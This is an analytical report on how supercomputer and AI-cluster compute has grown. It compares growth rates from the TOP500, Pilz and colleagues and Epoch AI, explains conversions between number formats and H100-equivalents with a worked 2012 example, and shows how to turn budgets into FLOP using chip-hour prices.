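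AI companies and scientific centres probably compete for the same hardware. On the November 2025 list, The Next Platform (2025) counted 21 new machines that combined Intel processors with Nvidia H100, H200 or B200 chips, which AI companies buy in bulk. These 21 supplied 47% of the FP64 speed that new machines added. The Next Platform also finds that the AI boom has made such chips scarcer and more expensive. It expects $200 million to buy much less FP64 performance in future machines than the same sum bought in El Capitan, so it advises scientific centres to make more use of the chips' matrix units and of mixed-precision methods.

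The prices of the leading machines may have outgrown public budgets. The Next Platform guesses that two planned American machines, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Discovery, will cost $6 billion and $4 billion respectively. The US Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds the laboratories that will house them, had a total budget of $8.24 billion in fiscal 2025. The Next Platform infers that the department will rent part of the machines' capacity rather than buy it all. These guesses are based on little information, but even at half these prices, either machine would cost several times as much as El Capitan.

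Competition for chips can't explain the whole pattern, though. Growth slowed around 2013, almost a decade before ChatGPT set off the rush for AI hardware. Scientific centres also continue to obtain accelerators. ServerNews counted 275 listed machines with accelerators in June and 291 in November. Submission to the list is voluntary, so 27 new entries could mean that owners built few machines or that they submitted few. Chip prices and AI demand are a plausible cause of the recent drop, but delivery dates and cancelled orders would be better evidence than the list.

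### AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

Many AI clusters are missing from the TOP500, so Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset. They searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and also searched country by country. They used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, then checked each candidate by hand. They added machines from the TOP500, company announcements and a database of notable AI models.

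To qualify, a system needed chips suited to AI and at least 1% of the speed of the leading system when it began operating. The search found 501 systems from 2019 to 2025, plus 225 older ones. The researchers estimated growth rates by fitting trends to the 57 confirmed and operational systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Speed here means peak 16-bit speed without sparsity.

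| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Fitted growth a year (90% interval) | Projection for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 (2.4–2.7) | 2 × 10²² |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 1.6 (1.5–1.8) | 2 million |
| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 1.9 (1.8–2.1) | $200 billion |
| Electrical power | 13 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 2.0 (1.6–2.2) | 9 gigawatts |

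Speed per chip also grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. AI chips in general improved more slowly, by a factor of 1.38 a year at 16 bits, most likely because the leading machines use the leading chips. Speed per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, nearly all of it from better chips. Total speed grew much faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year, so owners had to double their electricity supply every year or so to keep up that pace.

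The leading AI machines grew faster than scientific machines largely because spending on them nearly doubled every year, whereas the price of flagship scientific machines rose a few per cent a year. The speed of the fastest company-owned machines in the dataset grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the fastest public ones by 1.9. El Capitan, the largest public machine, had 22% of Colossus's speed.

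The rate of 2.5 times a year describes machines in the top ten, and the record grew much less steadily. From Summit in June 2019 to a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s in June 2024, the highest known speed rose only sevenfold, or 1.5 times a year. Colossus then multiplied it by eight in nine months. From January 2019 to March 2025 the record grew 1.9 times a year on average. The fitted rate is higher because Summit started far above the trend and later machines had to catch up with it. Projecting Summit's speed at 2.5 times a year would have put the June 2024 record at about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, fourteen times the actual figure.

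The projection for 2030 starts from Colossus and extends the fitted trends. The researchers think chip production and investment could probably support it, but power will likely be the limit. The projected machine would need nine gigawatts, which is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Developers might spread training runs over several sites instead.

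Machine speed also accounts for only part of the growth in training runs. Among company-owned machines, speed grew 3.0 times a year, measured in each machine's fastest number format. The duration of the largest runs grew 1.4 times a year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of 4.2 times a year, which matches the measured growth of the largest runs' compute from 2018 to 2024. But duration can't grow at that rate for long. The researchers calculate that the largest runs of 2030 would last 16 months. If developers want to avoid runs that long, machine speed will have to grow faster to sustain the trend.

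All these results come from a sample of 10–20% of the world's capacity, though it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. The sample covers about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and Google discloses little about its TPUs. The researchers expect 90% of their cost estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true cost.

### The largest AI data centers since 2024

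Epoch AI has since tracked the largest AI data centers site by site, and in June 2026 it reported that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its observed record holders were:

| Date | Site and owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | Papillion, Google | 80,000 |
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
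| 23 June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 300,000 |
| 14 October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| 23 December 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 470,000 |
| 27 February 2026 | Prometheus, Meta | 490,000 |
| 23 March 2026 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 690,000 |
| 28 May 2026 | Prometheus, Meta | 760,000 |

By November 2026 SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 held the record, with roughly 1.2 million H100e. That is 15 times Papillion's capacity 27 months earlier, which again gives a doubling time of about seven months. In late May 2026 the record was already about 50% above the 500,000 H100e that Pilz and colleagues had projected for June.

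Satellite images and permits make it possible to follow these sites even when their owners publish little. Images taken at different dates show when buildings go up and when cooling equipment appears. Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat, so the number and size of its cooling units indicate how much power it can use. Permits for generators and substations provide a check, because they often state a capacity. The analyst then divides the power by the amount each chip needs:

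number of chips = power of the site / power per chip, including cooling and other equipment

Colossus used about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. A 450-megawatt site with the same chips would hold about 300,000 H100e. If its chips were two years newer and energy efficiency had improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, the same power would support about 540,000 H100e. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so the estimate also relies on company statements, press reports and which chips were on sale when the site opened. Mistaking the chip generation can easily cause a larger error than misjudging the power.

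Epoch AI's records also allow a comparison between the United States and China. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. The world's largest site passed that level between September 2024 and February 2025, so Zhangbei was 11 to 16 months behind. Huawei's smaller site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with 81,000 H100e, roughly matches what Papillion had in August 2024, so in November 2026 it was about 27 months behind the world's largest site. Neither comparison covers either country's total capacity, or how much of it a Chinese developer can rent abroad.

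### Why the two AI growth rates differ

Epoch AI's rate works out to 3.3 times a year, while Pilz and colleagues found 2.5. Over five years, the higher rate would produce a machine four times as large as the lower rate would, so anyone projecting from these figures needs to know why they differ.

Ownership explains part of the difference between the growth rates. All of Epoch AI's record holders belong to companies, and the rate for company-owned machines in Pilz and colleagues' data is 2.7. The remaining gap, between 2.7 and 3.3, could come from differences in the period, the unit or the definition of a machine.

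The difference in units probably doesn't explain the gap between the two growth rates. Epoch AI derives H100e from 8-bit speeds, while Pilz and colleagues fitted their main trend to 16-bit speeds. When Pilz and colleagues counted each company machine at its fastest format, annual growth rose from a factor of 2.7 to 3.0. But much of that rise was a one-time gain, because Summit's chips were no faster at 8 bits than at 16, whereas an H100 is twice as fast. One extra doubling over six years multiplies annual growth by 1.12, which is enough to raise 2.7 to 3.0. By August 2024, most of the leading chips already had fast 8-bit arithmetic, so the same gain couldn't raise Epoch AI's rate.

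The difference in period matters more. Pilz and colleagues' data run from 2019, when the largest machines were built by governments for general science, to March 2025. Epoch AI's series begins after AI companies had started spending billions on single sites. A trend fitted to the longer period averages slow years with fast ones. But the shorter series covers less than two years, so its rate depends heavily on where it starts. The doubling time is eight months rather than seven if measured from Colossus 1 (200,000 H100e in February 2025) to Prometheus (760,000 in May 2026).

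Epoch AI's growth rate is probably also higher because of how it defines a machine. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center, so a site can set a new record whenever its owner completes another building. New Carlisle grew this way from 300,000 to 690,000 H100e in nine months. A data center of several separate clusters could also count in full towards Epoch AI's record even if its owner never used them together on one training run. Pilz and colleagues use a stricter definition.

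Both rates could also be wrong if the researchers missed some large machines. Missing early ones makes growth look too fast because the starting point is too low, while missing recent ones makes it look too slow. Governments publicise their machines more than companies do, and they owned most of the largest ones in 2019, so Pilz and colleagues' early data are probably more complete than their later data. By itself, this would make 2.5 an underestimate.

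Google's Papillion site suggests that the dataset may also understate the record. Pilz and colleagues list Meta's cluster as the leader in June 2024, with about 25,000 H100e. Less than two months later, Papillion had 80,000, according to later work by Epoch AI. Google had probably been installing chips there for some time, and it may have had other large sites in earlier years. If so, the record before 2024 was higher than the dataset shows, and Colossus's eightfold jump was partly due to which clusters companies had chosen to announce.

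With satellite images, analysts depend less on announcements, but they still have to know which sites to examine. The record for the largest site is also more sensitive to omissions than an average, because finding one very large site can change it. For a date between August 2024 and November 2026, the dated capacities of known sites are therefore a safer guide than a fitted growth rate. They are best read as a lower limit on the largest site that existed then.

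## Putting machines of different decades into one unit

The growth rates so far each hold within a single unit: HPL speed in FP64, peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or H100e at 8 bits. Many computers from before the 1990s have only a rating in MIPS (million instructions per second). To compare machines across these units, an analyst has to convert them in four steps:

1. Find the original measure. Note whether it counts instructions or floating-point operations, in which number format, and whether it is a peak or a measured speed.
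2. Decide which number format the AI work of that year used.
3. Find the machine's speed in that format, from a specification or a benchmark. Fall back on a general conversion ratio only if neither exists.
4. Record the conversion error as a factor, such as "within a factor of three".

The history of Nvidia's chips is a fair guide for the second step. Neural networks mostly ran in FP32 until the Volta generation of 2017 introduced tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in one instruction. According to Nvidia, Volta's tensor cores worked in FP16, Ampere's added BF16 (a 16-bit format with a wider range), Hopper's added FP8, and Blackwell's added a 4-bit format, NVFP4. Researchers often adopt a format later than chips first support it, and the year of adoption is the one that matters. According to Epoch AI, 8-bit formats are now widely used for serving models and for training at the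 major labs.

The error in the fourth step varies a great deal with the period. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known AI results, aims to be correct within a factor of two to three for systems since 2012, but only within a factor of ten for older ones. If two errors are independent, with factors a and b, they combine as follows:

combined factor = exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)²))

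If a conversion could be wrong by a factor of ten and utilization by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 11. The worst conversion therefore accounts for nearly all of the error, and refining the other inputs is a waste of effort.

### From MIPS to FLOP/s

MIPS counts every instruction equally, whether it adds two integers, fetches a number from memory or jumps to another part of the program. Instructions take different amounts of time, so a machine's rating depends on the mix it runs. Wikipedia's *Millions of instructions per second* notes that many published ratings are peak rates measured on artificial instruction sequences, and that real programs don't reach those rates.

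The number of floating-point operations per instruction also changed over time. A machine without floating-point hardware needs several instructions for one floating-point multiplication, while one with a coprocessor or vector unit can finish several multiplications in one clock cycle.

The largest comparison of the two measures is in a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Its authors, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, plotted computers' MIPS ratings against their best Linpack speeds. The logarithms of the two had a correlation of 0.79, and FLOP/s rose roughly as MIPS to the power of 0.89. More expensive machines seemed to produce fewer FLOP/s for each MIPS, although few computers in the data had all three figures. For forecasting, Sandberg and Bostrom chose a more cautious exponent of 0.8. One of their formulas implies this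 conversion:

million FLOP/s ≈ 2.3 × MIPS^0.8

For a computer rated at 100 MIPS, the formula gives about 92 million FLOP/s. But machines with the same MIPS rating differed in floating-point speed by at least a factor of 100, so the true value could easily be between 9 million and 900 million FLOP/s. The formula also seems to overestimate the speed of small early machines. At 1 MIPS it gives 2.3 million FLOP/s, or more than two floating-point operations per instruction, which a computer without vector hardware could hardly achieve.

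A ratio of MIPS to Linpack speed measured in one decade doesn't hold in another. In the same roadmap, MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and Linpack speed per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 40 years, the difference between those rates would change the ratio by a factor of about 90, while the exponent of 0.89 would change it only about sixfold for the same growth in MIPS. The roadmap's data therefore leave the size of the change uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

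Some historical series use "standard operations", a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. The economist William Nordhaus used this unit to rate computers back to the 19th century. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports his view that a million standard operations per second is about 1 MIPS, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom equate it with 20 million 32-bit additions per second. They also give Nordhaus's formula, which supports the 1 MIPS figure. Under the formula, a machine with 32-bit words and a million words of memory is credited with about 2.9 standard operations for each arithmetic operation it performs. Doubling the word length to 64 bits would raise the rating by 55% even if the arithmetic got no faster, so part of the growth in Nordhaus's series comes from longer words and larger memories.

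Special-purpose hardware can make a MIPS rating almost meaningless. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose record of the computers used in AI research is also in MIPS, estimated that the chips in the chess machine Deep Blue worked out moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would. He put the rest of the machine at only a thousand MIPS (Moravec 1998, *Power and Presence*). Neither figure converts usefully into FLOP/s, because the chess chips could not have trained a neural network.

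If a machine has a Linpack score, that score is better than a converted MIPS rating. Otherwise, it's often best to leave the MIPS rating unconverted. Most AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s manipulated symbols and did little floating-point arithmetic, so MIPS describes the computing power their programmers had more accurately than FLOP/s does. Conversion is necessary only to place those machines on one scale with later ones, and the converted figure should then be reported with its factor-of-ten uncertainty.

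### From FP64 to FP32, FP16 and FP8

Halving the number of bits doubles the speed for some pairs of formats on some chips. This rule is far off between FP64 and FP16, because designers decide separately how much of a chip to devote to each. The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. The figures for the B200, B300 and Rubin come from NVIDIA's specifications for its HGX boards. Each Blackwell board carries eight chips, so the table lists one-eighth of the board's total.

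| Chip | FP64 | FP32 | FP16 | FP8 | FP16 speed ÷ FP64 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 (2010) | 0.198 | 1.58 | – | – | – |
| H100 | 67 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 15 |
| B200 | 37 | 75 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 61 |
| B300 | 1.25 | 75 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 33 | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 121 |

The GTX 580, a gaming card, runs FP64 at one eighth of its FP32 speed, according to FPSBench's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580*. On an H100, the two speeds are equal if the FP64 work runs on tensor cores. On a B300, FP64 runs at one sixtieth of the FP32 speed.

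The B300 and B200 are equally fast in FP16, but the B300 has about a thirtieth of the B200's FP64 speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* explains that Nvidia gave up FP64 and 8-bit integer performance to make 4-bit arithmetic faster. Lockwood's technical notes on the B300 describe it as having "essentially no FP64 performance". Dividing the B300's FP16 speed by 15, the H100's ratio of FP16 to FP64 speed, would give 150 trillion FP64 operations per second, 120 times the real figure.

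One chip can have more than one FP64 speed. According to NVIDIA, the H100 reaches 67 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores and 34 trillion on its ordinary cores. The text above that specification still gives 60 trillion, as does the early datasheet from NVIDIA (2024). NVIDIA also uses the name "H100" for several products, and the datasheet rates the version on a standard expansion card 20% below the main one.

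These differences affect published estimates. The Chip Letter's *GPU Compute* calculates that matching the FP64 capability of the supercomputer Frontier would take about 46,000 H100s, assuming 26 trillion operations per second per chip. At the tensor-core speed of 67 trillion, about 18,000 would be enough. The smaller number is better for comparisons with the TOP500, because tensor cores can do most of HPL's arithmetic.

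Specifications published at a chip's launch need to be checked against later figures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* inferred an FP64 speed of 68 trillion operations per second and marked it with a question mark. NVIDIA's later figure for the board works out at 1.25 trillion, a 54th of that. The same table inferred 3,750 trillion for dense FP16, two-thirds more than the final 2,250 trillion. Copied without the question marks, those numbers would look like confirmed specifications.

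For its Rubin chip, NVIDIA lists 33 trillion FP64 operations per second on the chip's own FP64 units and 200 trillion for matrix multiplication that tensor cores emulate with lower-precision arithmetic. Rubin's FP16 speed is 121 times its FP64 speed by the first figure and 20 times by the second. The emulated speed may not help on the TOP500, which forbids emulation with integers.

### Limits of the H100-equivalent

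Because these ratios differ so much, an H100e total can't be converted to FP64, the precision that the TOP500 uses, unless the chip types are known. A company that reports one million H100e might have one million H100s, with a combined FP64 peak of 67 exaflop/s, about 24 times LineShine's. It might instead have 440,000 B300s, each counted as about 2.3 H100e. Their combined FP64 peak would be 0.55 exaflop/s, which is a fifth of LineShine's and 120 times lower than that of the H100s.

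For the same reason, comparing the TOP500's total with the world's stock of AI chips gives only a rough idea of scale if every chip is treated as an H100. A better method is to keep the AI chips in their own unit and convert the supercomputers to that unit, using the low-precision speed of each machine's processors.

Converting a machine into an equivalent number of H100s requires the machine's own speed in each number format, because the result depends on the format. LineShine equals about 41,000 H100s by peak FP64 speed, about 11,000 by peak FP16 speed (11 exaflop/s for LineShine), and about 20,000 by peak 8-bit speed. The FP16 and 8-bit figures are the relevant ones for AI, and even they differ by almost a factor of two.

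The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speeds matters for Rubin, whose FP8 speed is more than four times its FP16 speed. One Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100e by 8-bit speed and 4.0 by 16-bit speed. As Rubin chips replace older ones, two analysts who agree on every shipment could differ by a factor of two in their estimates of the world's computing power.

Epoch AI compares chips' prices using Total Processing Performance, which is speed multiplied by the number of bits, but the result still depends on the number format. A B300 scores 2.3 times as high as an H100 at FP8 but 3.4 times as high at FP4, because its 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed rather than twice. Even "8-bit" is ambiguous for this chip, since it can mean floating-point or integer. Lockwood lists the B300's dense speed on 8-bit integers as 154 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of the H100's. An automatic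 conversion that used the integer figure would make the B300 look far weaker than the H100.

It is therefore safest to report an H100e total with its number format and, if possible, its mix of chips. An analyst who has both can recalculate the total later.

### Sparsity and changes of format

NVIDIA's specifications mix sparse and dense speeds. Its HGX page lists FP16 speeds of 36 quadrillion operations per second for the B300 board and 32 quadrillion for the newer Rubin board, but only the B300 figure assumes sparsity. The B300 board's dense speed is 18 quadrillion, so the Rubin board is 1.8 times as fast.

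Halving a sparse speed doesn't always give the dense speed. The B300 board's 4-bit speed is 144 with sparsity and 108 without, so halving the sparse figure would understate the dense one by a third. The B200 board has the same sparse speed but a dense speed of only 72, so the two generations would look equally fast if compared by sparse 4-bit speed.

Dividing a total by the number of chips and comparing the result with the chip's dense specification is a quick way to catch most figures that wrongly include sparsity. The Chip Letter estimated that 550,000 H100s would add 400 exaflop/s of "32-bit tensor floating point", or about 727 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H100's dense speed in that format, TF32, is about 495 trillion, so the estimate evidently includes sparsity. Despite its name, TF32 keeps only 19 bits of each number. In ordinary FP32, the H100's speed is 67 trillion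 operations per second.

Part of a reported speedup can also come from a change in number format. NVIDIA says Blackwell Ultra, the design behind the B300, is 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but this compares 15 thousand trillion 4-bit operations per second with 2 thousand trillion 8-bit ones. When both chips use the 8-bit format FP8, they reach 5 and 2 thousand trillion, a gain of 2.5 times. The remaining factor of three comes from switching to 4-bit numbers.

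The choice of number format can also alter a conclusion about policy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that if no American chips reached China, the United States would gain between 21 and 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. The figure depends on whether Blackwell chips count at their FP8 or FP4 speed.

Gains from smaller number formats are real for a researcher whose network works as well in FP16 as in FP32, because the same chip can do more work. From the GTX 580 to the H100, speed in the usual format for AI rose from 1.58 trillion operations per second in FP32 to 989 trillion in FP16, a factor of about 630. FP32 speed alone rose 42-fold, and the move to FP16 on tensor cores supplied the other factor of 15. The factor of 630 is the right one for estimating what researchers could do. But a forecaster who projects it forward assumes that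 number formats will keep shrinking, and there is little room left below 4 bits.

Whether to use a new number format's speed in the estimate also depends on whether the machines are training models or running them. NVIDIA reports that trained models run nearly as accurately in NVFP4 as in FP8, often within about 1%. That supports using 4-bit speeds to estimate how many users a fleet can serve. It is weaker evidence about training, where small errors can accumulate over many steps. For 2026, FP8 is a reasonable choice for estimating training compute, and reporting the FP16 result as well allows comparison with earlier years.

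### The year 2012 worked in full

In 2012 a network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and its success led many researchers to train neural networks on GPUs. The same year, Google trained a much larger network on 16,000 processor cores. This became known as the "cat" experiment because one of the network's units learned to respond to cats' faces from unlabelled pictures. In November, Titan at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee became the world's fastest supercomputer. Any of the three could represent the compute available in 2012. FP32 was the usual format for neural networks, so it is the one to convert them to.

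**AlexNet.** Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* lists 512 cores running at 1,544 megahertz, and each core can do one multiply-add, or two operations, per cycle:

peak speed = 512 × 1.544 × 10⁹ × 2 = 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s

The card also has a slower clock, at 772 megahertz, which drives other parts of the chip. *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011), an entry in an online catalogue of GPUs, gives the same peak speed but labels the 1,544-megahertz clock as the memory's. A reader who recalculated the peak from that entry would probably use 772 and get half the right answer. (AlexNet's cards had 3 gigabytes of memory, twice the standard amount, but OpenAI assigns them the same speed.)

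For two cards and 5.5 days of 86,400 seconds, the most the hardware could have done is:

peak total = 2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 × 86,400 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

OpenAI also counted the operations that the training required. The network saw 1.2 million images 90 times. One pass of an image through it takes 0.75 billion multiply-adds, each worth two operations. A factor of three covers this forward pass and the backward pass that adjusts the network, which costs about twice as much:

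operations = 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Dividing the count by the peak total gives a utilization of about 32% for the cards. OpenAI usually assumes 33% for GPUs, based on its own experience, and that assumption would have given nearly the same result here. In the other examples where OpenAI shows both methods, the results differ by less than 50%. Epoch AI prefers counting when a paper gives enough detail, because estimating from hardware usually requires assuming a utilization.

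**Google's experiment.** The run lasted three days. The speed of Google's cores has to be an assumption, and the processors in Titan offer a plausible one. They ran at 2.2 billion cycles per second and could do eight FP32 operations per core per cycle, or 17.6 billion operations per second. If Google's cores were equally fast, then:

peak speed = 16,000 × 17.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

peak total = 2.8 × 10¹⁴ × 3 × 86,400 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

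Server processors of the time varied in how many operations they could do per cycle, so both results could be wrong by a factor of about two. At the 17% utilization OpenAI assumes for ordinary processors, the work done would be roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 25 times AlexNet's.

**Titan.** TOP500 lists an HPL speed of 17.6 petaflop/s and a peak of 27.1, both in FP64. To convert the machine to FP32, one has to go back to its parts. TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2012* describes 18,688 nodes, each with a Tesla K20 GPU and a 16-core processor. OpenAI gives a K20 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so the GPUs alone reach:

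peak speed = 18,688 × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

This figure is slightly low because the GPU in the list is the K20x, a faster version, and because the ordinary processors would add about 8%. Doubling the FP64 peak would have given an even lower figure, 5.4 × 10¹⁶.

Titan never trained AlexNet, so the table gives it the same 5.5 days for comparison.

| | Peak speed, FP32 (FLOP/s) | Time | Peak total (FLOP) | Peak speed relative to AlexNet's cards |
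|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, two GTX 580s | 3.2 × 10¹² | 5.5 days | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Google, 16,000 cores | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3 days | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 90 |
| Titan, 18,688 GPUs | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 days | 3.1 × 10²² | 20,000 |

The answer for 2012 thus varies about 20,000-fold depending on what "available" means. The low end is two gaming cards, launched at $499 each, that a student could buy, and the high end is the largest machine in the world. No plausible conversion error is nearly that large, so deciding whose compute to estimate matters more than refining any specification.

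Careless conversion would still have distorted the comparison. In FP64, Titan's peak is 69,000 times that of the two cards, because gaming cards are slow in that format. Someone who took each number from the most convenient source might divide Titan's HPL speed by the cards' FP32 peak and get only 5,600. Mixing durations would distort the comparison more. Titan's peak total for a whole year is more than a million times AlexNet's for 5.5 days, but that ratio includes a factor of 66 from comparing a year with 5.5 days.

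AlexNet's two cards amount to 0.003 H100e, the unit used for recent AI chips, if their FP32 speed is compared with the H100's FP16 speed. Those were the usual formats of their times. Compared with the H100's FP32 speed, the cards amount to 0.05 H100e. The first figure is better for estimating how much more a researcher can do now, and the second for estimating how much faster the same arithmetic has become.

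Titan's figure is also a ceiling that AI researchers in 2012 could not have reached, even with the whole machine to themselves. OpenAI notes that few researchers used GPUs for machine learning before that year, and that the infrastructure for training on many GPUs at once was still uncommon from 2012 to 2014. Most of the notable results from those years used one to eight GPUs, each rated at one to two trillion operations per second. That puts the practical range for a single experiment at about 10¹² to 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. AlexNet was near the lower end of that range, and Google's 16,000 cores were far above it.

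## From budgets to compute: the price of computation

Many records of AI research are in money: a grant, a company's cloud bill, a government programme. To turn a budget into operations, divide it by the price of using one chip for an hour, then multiply by the useful work a chip does in that hour:

FLOP = dollars ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

At $2 an hour, $1 buys half an hour on an H100. At one-third utilization, the GPU performs 1,800 s × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 1/3, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, in that time. This is slightly more than it took to train AlexNet, though AlexNet was trained in FP32. A budget of $1 million buys about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

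Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the formula in reverse to estimate the cost of known training runs. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a utilization of 15% to 35% for the main part of training. Across those ranges, $1 million buys between 1.8 × 10²³ and 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

In each of thousands of simulations, Denain and Wu drew one price and one utilization for all of a company's models. They reasoned that both depend largely on market conditions, which affect every model alike. Drawing them separately for each model would have let high and low errors cancel, making the total look more certain than it was.

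### Buying and renting

A customer who rents chips can read the price per chip-hour off the bill. That price already covers the provider's electricity, building and profit, so adding those would count them twice. An owner has to calculate the price per chip-hour by dividing the purchase price by the number of hours the chip will run.

The example here is Colossus, whose hardware cost about $35,000 per chip and which drew 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The other assumptions in the table are round numbers for illustration.

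| Cost | Assumption | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $35,000 spread over four years | 1.00 |
| Electricity | 1.5 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | 0.12 |
| Building and cooling | $10 million per megawatt, spread over 15 years | 0.11 |
| Financing | 10% a year on half the hardware price, the average amount outstanding | 0.20 |
| Total, before staff and repairs | | 1.43 |

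The chip's working life matters most. Spreading the hardware cost over six years lowers the total to $1.10, and spreading it over three raises it to $1.76. Accountants and investors disagree about which is right. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming six years, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an account of the rental market by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits this way (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The market has since moved towards the longer figure. SemiAnalysis found that by early 2026 customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, some through 2028.

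Owning a chip can cost more than renting one if the chip is often idle. Someone who uses the chip in the table half the time pays about $2.70 per hour of use, more than many renters do. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, lists a single H100 card at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, not including a server. It lists rents of $2.20 to $12.29 an hour for the same chip.

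The most serious mistake with purchases is to treat a year's spending on chips as a year's rent. Suppose a laboratory buys 1,000 chips for $35 million on 1 July. They provide 4.4 million chip-hours by the end of December and keep working for years afterwards. Dividing $35 million by a rent of $2 per chip-hour gives 17.5 million chip-hours, about four times what the chips provided that year. Spending figures can also lead to an underestimate. Denain and Wu note that the Chinese AI company Z.ai reports what it pays outside providers for research compute but gives no separate figure for research on its own hardware. An estimate based only on those fees will therefore be somewhat low.

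Renting was once a much worse bargain. AI Impacts estimated that cloud computing in 2015 cost about a hundred times as much as other ways of getting the same speed. The rented machine whose price it tracked had only CPUs, so the difference between CPUs and GPUs probably explains much of the gap.

### The long price record

For years before cloud rental, the evidence is mostly speed per dollar of purchase price. Studies that cover decades adjust the dollars for inflation, which is right for measuring progress but can distort an estimate of what a particular budget bought. A Cray X-MP/48 cost $15 million in 1984 and ran at 0.8 gigaflop/s, which is $18.75 million per gigaflop/s ($42.8 million in 2013 dollars). A 1984 budget of $1 million therefore bought about 53 million FLOP/s. Dividing that budget by the inflation-adjusted price would give 23 million, because the budget is in 1984 dollars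 and the price is in 2013 dollars.

Nordhaus's 2001 study goes back furthest. According to AI Impacts, he took much of his data from Moravec and adjusted costs with the consumer price index. He found that computing power per dollar didn't improve before 1940, but grew by an average of 55% a year from then on. Growth was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year after 1980. The scale on his main chart seems to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude, so prices read from it need checking against another source, but the error doesn't affect the growth rates.

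Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber later extended another series to 2014 and found nearly the same rate since 1940. Their series also came largely from Moravec, so the agreement adds less support than an independent series would. Sandberg and Bostrom's slower rate for Linpack speed comes from a different collection of processor prices, compiled by John McCallum, and has a 95% interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years per tenfold gain.

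AI Impacts compared these studies in 2015 and concluded that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. For 2011 to 2017 alone, it found much slower growth, tenfold every 10 to 16 years. For today's AI chips, Epoch AI finds growth of 37% a year, close to the figure in the title of its earlier analysis, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024).

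A tenfold gain every T years is a yearly growth factor of 10^(1/T), which puts the results on one scale:

| Study | What it measures per dollar | Period | Years per tenfold gain | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard operations per second | 1940–2001 | 5 | 1.55 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 1940–2014 | 5 | 1.56 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Linpack FLOP/s | 1940s–2008 | 7.7 | 1.35 |
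| AI Impacts, long run | MIPS or FLOP/s | About 1990–2015 | 4 | 1.78 |
| AI Impacts, short run | Peak FP32 speed of GPUs | 2011–2017 | 10–16 | 1.15–1.26 |
| Epoch AI | Peak speed of AI chips | Current | 7.3 | 1.37 |

Over ten years, the computation a dollar buys grows 4-fold at the slowest of these rates, 23-fold at Epoch AI's, and more than 300-fold at the fastest.

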